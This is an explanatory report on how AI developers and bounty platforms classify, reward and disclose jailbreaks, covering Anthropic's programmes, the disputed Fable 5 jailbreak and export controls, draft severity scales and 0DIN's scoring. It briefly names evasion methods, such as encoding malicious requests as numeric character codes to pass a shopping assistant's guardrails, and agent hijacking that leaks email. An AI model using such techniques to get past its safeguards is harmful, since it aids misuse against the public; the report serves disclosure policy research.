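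Anthropic also promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but the policy sets no deadline for answering emailed jailbreaks. Anthropic's voluntary commitments page and its bounty policy list different email addresses for reporting jailbreaks.

The bounty policy doesn't mention prompt injection, although Anthropic sells agents. It covers ways to bypass the permission check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks the user before running a command. A prompt injection that made Claude Code run a command without asking would probably qualify, because the check is part of the software. In May, Anthropic was working on a general fix for such flaws and warned that it would probably close many reports as duplicates.

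### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that on August 8, 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic already had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* described the new bounty as a test of safeguards it hadn't yet deployed. The bounty paid up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

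In one round, 183 active participants tried to defeat a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that check a conversation against a list of principles about what Claude may discuss. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. A later public challenge offered prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and four teams received a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne.

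In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of the classifiers, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round was by invitation only and ended on May 18. Anthropic wanted to test the stricter protections that its safety policy requires for more capable models before applying them. Anthropic's early rounds could reveal a danger before release, while OpenAI's biology bounty tests products already on sale, so a successful entry reveals a danger the public already faces.

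On May 22, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public platforms.

The bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks still required a non-disclosure agreement in August 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its terms, which forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent. Secrecy protects the public until a jailbreak is fixed, but after that it mostly prevents other developers from learning whether the same technique works on their models.

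### The launch and a disputed jailbreak

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5 to everyone else.

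Fable 5's safeguards included refusal training, later analysis of usage for signs of misuse, and classifiers that could block a request or an answer during a conversation. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Users would see more needless refusals, but an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would reach only harmless material.

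Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes from Anthropic's model card that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

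Shortly after the launch, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cyber security, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company rejected the claim, saying that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic accepted that users could get past the model's conversational refusals, but said this didn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. In its view, a real jailbreak would have to bypass those safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.

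This definition is narrower than the one Anthropic used in 2024, which described a jailbreak as a way to get around a system's built-in safety measures and elicit normally restricted responses. Refusal training is a built-in safety measure, so Pliny's result could count as a jailbreak under the older definition, as it could under NIST's. Anthropic had a good case that the result wasn't dangerous, but its claim that there was no jailbreak depended on not counting refusal training as a safeguard.

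### Amazon's report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were also testing Fable 5 that week. They found a way round its safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a previously planned conversation about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all leading models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the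 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Sources gave conflicting accounts of June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic at first refused to do anything, but a source close to the company denied this.

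The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States, including many of Anthropic's own employees. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

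Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without agreement. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the directive, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

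Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported request and leaves the model's underlying ability intact. Anthropic therefore stopped one jailbreak in under three weeks without removing the ability it revealed, much as OpenAI does when it patches a universal jailbreak.

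### Three classifications of one report

On the day of the directive, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". By June 30, Anthropic had a more detailed scheme. A minor jailbreak gets a little way past the classifiers and reaches only the safety margin or ambiguous material. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. It now rated the finding as less serious than "narrow", perhaps because it had spent the intervening weeks testing it.

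The government treated the same finding as grounds for a national security control. Its letter didn't give specific reasons, so its reasoning has to be inferred from what officials told reporters. One told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This reasoning is based on what the model could do without its safeguards. If the safeguards are all that keep the public from using Mythos, a way around them is worrying even if it has yielded little so far.

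That position is coherent but hard to apply to a technology whose safeguards all have flaws. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials demanded guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. The government approved Fable 5 without such guardrails, so it must have accepted a lower standard by the end of June.

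The directive is also weak evidence of how the US government would classify jailbreaks in general. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its models, and was angry that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company with suspected Chinese ties. Senator Mark Warner, who supports some export limits on AI, questioned whether objective security concerns motivated the decision, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

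Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had privately asked for her opinion of the Amazon report, went further than Anthropic did. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests. She considered the model's behaviour the most valuable thing AI could do for defenders and wrote, "That is not a guardrail bypass." Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop quotes them as saying that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

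Her description doesn't quite match Anthropic's. The company accepts that the technique produced behaviour its safeguards would normally block, although it considers that behaviour routine defensive work. Under NIST's definition, deliberately getting round a technical restriction is enough for a misuse attack, even if the restriction is unwise. Moussouris's argument is more convincing as a criticism of what Anthropic chose to block. If defenders need a capability every day, a successful request for it shows that the safeguard is too broad.

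Moussouris also predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. She was partly wrong that it could not be fixed, since the new classifier stops the reported technique, but partly right that a fix would weaken the model, since the classifier also interrupts more legitimate coding. After Fable 5 returned, she complained that the United States was still slowing defenders down.

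Anthropic was rating the output, the government was worried about the model behind the safeguards, and Moussouris was defending the request. They could therefore have agreed on everything Fable 5 wrote and still disagreed about how to classify it.

### The test of added capability

Anthropic's case rested on whether the jailbroken model gave an attacker anything that other available models wouldn't. It ran the tasks from Amazon's report on several of them and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. The company concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

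Google and OpenAI use cruder versions of this test when they exclude jailbreaks that add nothing to what is available elsewhere. Anthropic's version is better suited to a model that can do new work as well as repeat facts, because the model's output may be something nobody has written down. It is also easier to check than a claim about biology, because anyone with the report and access to the other models can run the same tasks.

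But comparing outputs shows only what the researchers obtained, and the technique may be able to elicit much more. To rule out greater danger, someone has to use the same technique to ask for things that weaker models can't do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capabilities, but its account of the tests describes only comparisons on the tasks in the report.

The standard also weakens as the industry advances. Once several developers have released models with a dangerous ability, each can point to the others and say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. That may be true of each jailbreak alone, but attackers still benefit from having several models to choose from. To avoid this, developers would have to judge some abilities too dangerous to supply even when a competitor already supplies them.

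Critics' more basic objection was that Anthropic was judging its own case. It ran the comparison, chose the other models and picked the outside expert who read the report. It also had two products offline and had filed to go public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers generally have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. In mid-June, Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the open letter's signers were relying on general knowledge of such models.

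Anthropic's view has some independent support. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This evidence is secondhand and concerns the safeguards as a whole, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, and officials there would have had little reason to let a false account stand. Amazon is also less likely to have deliberately exaggerated its report, because the report damaged a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion. The government hasn't published an assessment that would let outsiders compare the two sides.

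CNAS proposes keeping much of the same test but having CAISI and the National Security Agency apply it. They would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and try it on models from across the industry. They would then rate four things: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain the technique. The danger rating would still be lower if the capability was already available elsewhere. A government assessor would have no product to protect, though after June 2026 developers might doubt that it was free of political pressure.

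### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is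 likely soon, but can't lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

The scale therefore turns Anthropic's position in the June dispute into a general rule. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding gave little or no capability gain and would probably be CJS-0. The government's concern, that someone had found a way through the barrier around Mythos, would affect the rating only if an assessor decided that the formula understated the risk. Anthropic uses the same distinction in its safeguards. It classes the discovery of vulnerabilities that other models can't easily find as "high-risk dual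 use", which it aims to block, and the discovery of those that other tools can already find as low-risk.

The scale scores a jailbreak's technique as well as its consequences, whereas Microsoft bases severity only on consequences. Two jailbreaks that produce the same exploit can get different levels if one works on many tasks or is already circulating online. A universal jailbreak will therefore usually rank above a prompt that works once, which solves a problem that Microsoft's content list leaves open.

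On the discoverability axis, however, a technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the maximum score if it has been published. A researcher who keeps a discovery confidential may therefore receive a lower rating than they would for publishing it. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it would be a poor basis for deciding rewards.

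Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Its author welcomes a shared vocabulary but warns that organisations misused the older system by fixing whatever had the highest score, even though the score didn't show whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine mattered. The draft scale likewise doesn't account for where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in an agent with access to a company's servers.

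That criticism is stronger for hijacked agents than for the misuse Anthropic has in mind. Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 for help with a cyberattack is usually the model's user and chooses the target, so what the jailbreak adds to the attacker's abilities matters more than the permissions in any one deployment. When a jailbreak lets an outsider control someone else's agent, those permissions matter a great deal, and the four axes don't cover them.

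Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale whose owners use it to rate their own products. It suggests merging the work with a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that OWASP is developing, although Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project. Anthropic's rule against lowering a score offers some protection, but it applies only after the company has scored each axis. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, and they want other developers to join and similar standards to cover other catastrophic risks.

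In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write it, but none of them appears to have adopted it for jailbreaks of its own models.

### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic also launched a HackerOne programme for reporting potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it pays nothing and doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone can submit a finding, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels at all hours. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, it promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

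Anthropic also agreed to tell government officials about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards with them for independent testing. Designated officials will get access before release to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. These promises address a failure in June, when officials heard about the jailbreak from Amazon before Anthropic had agreed with them on how serious it was.

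Anthropic now handles cyber jailbreaks much as a security team handles vulnerabilities, with a public reporting channel, a severity scale and coordinated publication. It still doesn't call them security vulnerabilities or include them in its security bounty. In practice it treats them as a separate category, as the British officials who proposed safeguard bypass programmes had suggested.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think cyber jailbreaks have an open channel and weapons-related ones a closed programme because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, since the cyber channel directly followed the suspension. Safety is also a reason to treat the two differently, because a published biology prompt could help people cause harm that no software update can repair. That justifies keeping jailbreaks confidential until they are fixed and handling the answers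 carefully, but it doesn't explain why only invited researchers can use the weapons programme.

### The four sample reports

Anthropic's three main channels would treat the sample reports as follows, if the model or agent in the first three belongs to Anthropic.

| Report | Security bounty | Universal jailbreak bounty | Cyber jailbreak programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude chat | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
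| Biology jailbreak | Out of scope | In scope for invited researchers if it passes the test | Out of scope |
| Email leak | Unclear, but likelier to qualify if the software failed to enforce a permission | Out of scope | Probably out of scope |
| Refund | Out of scope unless Anthropic's own software is at fault | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The researcher with the rude chat can only email it to Anthropic. An uninvited researcher with the biology jailbreak can also only email it, although it might have earned up to $25,000 in the May 2025 round. Anthropic provides an address for jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they say that such a researcher has nowhere safe to send one. But the sender has no promised deadline, published scale or clear legal protection. A researcher with a comparable cyber jailbreak would have a public programme and a draft scale,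 but no payment.

The draft scale would not be easy to apply to biology. To measure capability gain, an assessor would have to ask several other models the same dangerous questions and judge whether Claude's answers were more useful, which is much harder than checking whether code runs.

The email leak is harder to classify under Anthropic's scheme than under Google's or OpenAI's, which both have explicit categories for hijacked agents. A failed permission check would be a fault in Anthropic's code, but if the agent had permission to send email and obeyed the hidden text, the leak might look like an issue with model responses. The cyber scale doesn't fit the leak either. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block help with moving stolen data, but forwarding an email requires no expertise, so the capability gain could be close to zero even though the victim has lost private messages.

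The shop is probably responsible for the refund problem, since it built the assistant or set its rules. Anthropic lists fraud and scams among the activities its cyber classifiers don't cover, so tricking the assistant into paying a refund wouldn't count as a cyber jailbreak. If a flaw in Anthropic's software had let the customer trigger the payment, the security bounty could apply. That bounty excludes issues with the model's responses, such as a promise of a refund that wasn't paid.

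## Other developers and bounty platforms

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public security bounties. Few other AI companies mention jailbreaks in their policies. Many companies rely on bounty platforms, which have their own categories. Mozilla's 0DIN buys jailbreaks of other companies' models as security findings.

### What most vendors' policies cover

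Piao and colleagues took their 264 vendors from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner. The lists cover companies that make models, tools for training them, or applications built on them, but not companies that only add a chatbot to their website. The researchers searched the web, the main bounty platforms and the security contact files that websites publish, and found 168 policy documents.

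Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided what these vendors had written into 422 passages and sorted them by subject. To check the method, two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

If each of the 11 mentions of jailbreaks in the policies came from a different vendor, about 1% of the sampled vendors explicitly accepted jailbreaks, 3% explicitly excluded them, and 96% didn't mention them. The large developers are therefore typical of the companies that have addressed jailbreaks, but not of the industry as a whole.

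Vendors were somewhat more willing to accept "harmful or insecure output", which was in scope in 10 of 22 mentions. A successful jailbreak usually produces harmful output, so a researcher might have more success reporting the output than the jailbreak. However, the category is broad, and some of those vendors may have meant other problems.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

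- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These vendors explain how to report AI flaws. The group includes nine "active supporters", among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. A company can be an active supporter and still exclude jailbreaks.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** These vendors accept reports of security flaws but haven't updated their policies for AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Of these, 96 had no reporting channel that the researchers could find, and seven refused AI reports. Tripadvisor did so in December 2018, the earliest mention of AI in any of the policies.

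A developer may act on a report of an AI flaw even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI wording in its policy but still fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Running code on someone else's machine is a familiar security flaw, so Cursor didn't need a special rule for it. A jailbreak that only produces text fits no such older category, so its finder can predict much less about how a developer will respond when the policy doesn't mention AI.

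Eight vendors said they excluded AI flaws because the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the results weren't reproducible. Only two, including OpenAI, argued that the flaws couldn't be patched. These reasons applied to AI flaws of all kinds, not only jailbreaks, but they suggest that OpenAI's argument about fixability is unusual and that most vendors use the older criterion of how much damage a flaw does.

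The study has gaps that matter especially for jailbreaks. The researchers couldn't see the rules of ten vendors' private bounties, and developers that pay for jailbreaks often do so privately. The sample also leaves out many smaller firms that build on another company's model. The counts stop in August 2025, before Google opened its AI bounty and OpenAI opened its safety bounty.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, whereas the policies focused on technical flaws such as data access and model theft. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, which probably overrepresent offensive chatbots and underrepresent flaws that companies fix quietly. Even so, the comparison suggests that vendors pay least for reports of widely publicized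 problems such as discrimination, toxic content and misinformation.

### Do most laboratories exclude jailbreaks?

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in the online publication AI Frontiers that most leading laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely. They wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude them.

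They tested Google's feedback function, which let them complain about a particular answer but not describe the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgement and had no way to follow a report. They also cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices. Its summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Those grades are weak evidence of how developers handle jailbreak reports, because they cover much more than disclosure and Google received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with jailbreak bounties.

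Meta's bug bounty programme accepts reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. As of April 2026, its scope page neither mentioned jailbreaks nor explicitly excluded them, but a jailbreak that only produces text would probably not qualify. Meta has reason to limit weak reports because its programme is large. It received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid for almost 600, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025).

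xAI's exclusion is explicit. As of February 2026, xAI told researchers to email its safety team about "model safety issues (prompt injection, jailbreaking, etc)" and to send product security flaws to its bounty on HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the bounty's rule that "model issues are out of scope". By putting prompt injection on the safety side, xAI goes further than Google or Microsoft, which both pay for injections that steal a user's data. Read literally, xAI's policy would send even a hijacked agent that leaks email to the unpaid channel.

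In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to "take every report seriously", and it may have acted on the report without telling him.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. As evidence of this fear, the article notes that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability, but later backed away from it. But OpenAI also invites researchers to find biology jailbreaks, so fear of liability evidently doesn't always stop a company from asking for reports.

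Amazon uses the impact test. Piao and colleagues quote Amazon's explanation that problems such as hallucinations may be "about responsible AI usage", with "no clear application security impact". The same reasoning would exclude most jailbreaks, but Amazon has fixed at least one. In February 2025, 0DIN described how its researchers got malicious requests past the guardrails of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by writing them as numeric character codes. 0DIN said Amazon dealt with the problem quickly.

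The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven companies, including DeepSeek, and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks in July 2025, although OpenAI launched its first biology bounty that month. DeepSeek's 2025 reply to CERT/CC suggests that it doesn't regard jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. The comparison did not include Mistral, and CERT/CC recorded no statement from the company.

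Barton-Cooper and Gleave are therefore broadly right that few developers pay for jailbreaks. Their claim that only two developers offer a reporting route is harder to defend, because xAI publishes a reporting address and Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content through its security portal. They argue more convincingly that an address is of little use if nobody replies.

### Bugcrowd and HackerOne

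Bugcrowd and HackerOne make money from running bounties for other companies, so they have a reason to favour broad scopes. Their categories also affect how researchers describe findings. According to Piao and colleagues, both platforms have added OWASP's list of language model risks to their submission forms. A researcher can therefore choose an AI category even when the vendor's policy doesn't mention AI.

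On December 19, 2023, Bugcrowd (2023) first added language model flaws to the Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy it uses to classify and prioritise reports. Bugcrowd's *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* explains that the new entries overlap with OWASP's list to keep the definitions consistent, and credits a member of OWASP's core team. Anyone following OWASP's 2023 wording would have filed a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection.

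A category on the form doesn't oblige the customer to accept the report. OpenAI's security bounty, for example, opened on Bugcrowd with jailbreaks excluded.

HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for its customers, distinguishes AI security from AI safety. It gives "evading safeguards" as an example of a safety problem, along with hallucinations and biased output. Its security examples include leaked system prompts and "adversarial input exploitation that triggers unintended model behavior". The last example also describes most jailbreaks, so the two categories overlap.

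HackerOne recommends paying more for security flaws as their impact grows, with a suggested minimum of $5,000 for a critical flaw. For safety problems, it recommends "flags", which are forbidden results that each carry a fixed payment based on severity. For example, a prompt that makes a model generate an image containing blood might earn $250.

HackerOne recommends flags because many different prompts can trigger the same problem. Google's argument that nobody could pay for an unlimited number of jailbreaks is weaker against bounties for flags, since a company that paid only once for each flag would know its maximum bill in advance, however many prompts worked.

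HackerOne also lets its customers decide what their bounty programmes cover. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks through a private programme on HackerOne, while xAI excludes jailbreaks from its bounty on the same platform.

### How 0DIN prices and scores jailbreaks

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, founded the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in 2024. 0DIN pays researchers for flaws in other companies' models. In its October 2026 terms, 0DIN calls what it buys "security vulnerabilities" and includes "guardrail jailbreaks" among them, with severity ratings from Low to High.

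0DIN treats a prompt that only affects what a model writes as a flaw in the model, and one that makes an application disclose data, change data or run commands without authorisation as a flaw in the application. Microsoft and Google make a similar distinction to decide what belongs in their security bounties, while 0DIN pays for both kinds of flaw at different rates. Application flaws earn between $1,000 and $15,000. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* offered $500 to $1,000 for a guardrail jailbreak, although the October terms allow up to $5,000 for a finding rated High.

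The June list covered models from most of the companies discussed above, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.2. 0DIN's exclusions in the list included Claude jailbreaks that only produced information about illegal drugs.

Ordinary severity scores do not help much in setting bounties for jailbreaks. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which xAI asks its bounty hunters to use, scores impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a jailbreak that only produces text scores zero whether the text is an insult or instructions for making a nerve agent.

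0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is an alternative that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

Each variable ranges from 0 to 1. BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, or retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, and is zero if it can't be adapted to another subject. FD, or fidelity, measures how detailed and correct the answers are.

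0DIN has five standard tests of a jailbreak's output: methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent, anthrax, and the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. A result qualifies for submission if it scores at least 70%, or 80% for Harry Potter. The jailbreak must also work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Cohere's Command R, because 0DIN considers those models too willing to break content rules.

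0DIN's formula doesn't account for how dangerous the output is, although 0DIN says it does, because fidelity measures only the output's quality. For example, a jailbreak that works only on biology, and on only one of 31 models from one of five vendors, would score about 3.2 if its answers were of 90% quality. A jailbreak that only makes models recite Harry Potter, with the same quality but on all 31 models from all five vendors, would score 6.7. The formula is useful for comparing techniques on the same subject, but not for comparing the danger of jailbreaks on different subjects.

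0DIN rates danger separately with its *Social Impact Score (SIS)*, which has five levels, from minor nuisances to threats to life on a mass scale. 0DIN says on its website that it ties rewards to "real-world harm potential, not technical novelty", but its terms make payments discretionary, so neither score guarantees a particular reward.

### Two sample reports under 0DIN's scheme

Applying 0DIN's rules to the rude chat and the biology jailbreak gives the following results, assuming that both affect a model on its list.

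| Report | Social Impact Score | Standard test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude chat | Level 1, minimal risk | None for abusive language | Probably refused, or a small payment |
| Biology jailbreak | Level 5, critical risk | Anthrax, if the answers cover it | Accepted as a guardrail jailbreak if it passes |

The rude chat is almost identical to 0DIN's example of a Level 1 violation, getting past a filter for inappropriate language in a private conversation. The biology jailbreak fits the example for Level 5, which includes instructions for biological weapons. 0DIN therefore separates the two reports more clearly than Google's published criteria do.

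The payment reflects the difference less well. At June's prices, the biology jailbreak would earn at most $1,000, a fiftieth of OpenAI's top reward for a universal biology jailbreak. The October terms allow $5,000 for a High finding, which is still only a tenth of OpenAI's top reward. A researcher with a place in OpenAI's programme has little financial reason to choose 0DIN, but one OpenAI has rejected might have more.

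### Jailbreaks that developers exclude and 0DIN accepts

0DIN can pay for a jailbreak that the model's developer excludes from its own bounty. In July 2026, 0DIN (2026) published a guardrail jailbreak of Grok 2 and Grok 3, which it rated Low. xAI's bounty excludes such findings. If the jailbreak worked only on Grok, it would also fail the requirement in 0DIN's evaluation framework that a jailbreak succeed on a model from another developer.

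Selling a jailbreak to 0DIN doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it. Once 0DIN has a contract with the researcher, it tries to contact the developer and gives an overview of the flaw. The developer can then choose to receive the full report. A developer that regards jailbreaks as a content issue may have no team that would ask for the report.

The public may wait a long time for the details of a jailbreak. 0DIN gives vendors that respond up to 120 days before it publishes an application flaw. It publishes a jailbreak only when it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models, and the researcher has to keep the details confidential until then. 0DIN dates the disclosure of the Grok jailbreak to July 2025, almost a year before publication. Its *Public Disclosures* page lists 92 published findings and 790 hidden ones, and advertises early access to the hidden ones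 for paying customers.

That delay gives developers time to respond and keeps working prompts away from the public. It also gives 0DIN something to sell, and therefore a commercial reason to call jailbreaks vulnerabilities and keep them unpublished. Because 0DIN doesn't own the models, it can't authorise tests of them, so it may pay a researcher who has no legal protection from the developer.
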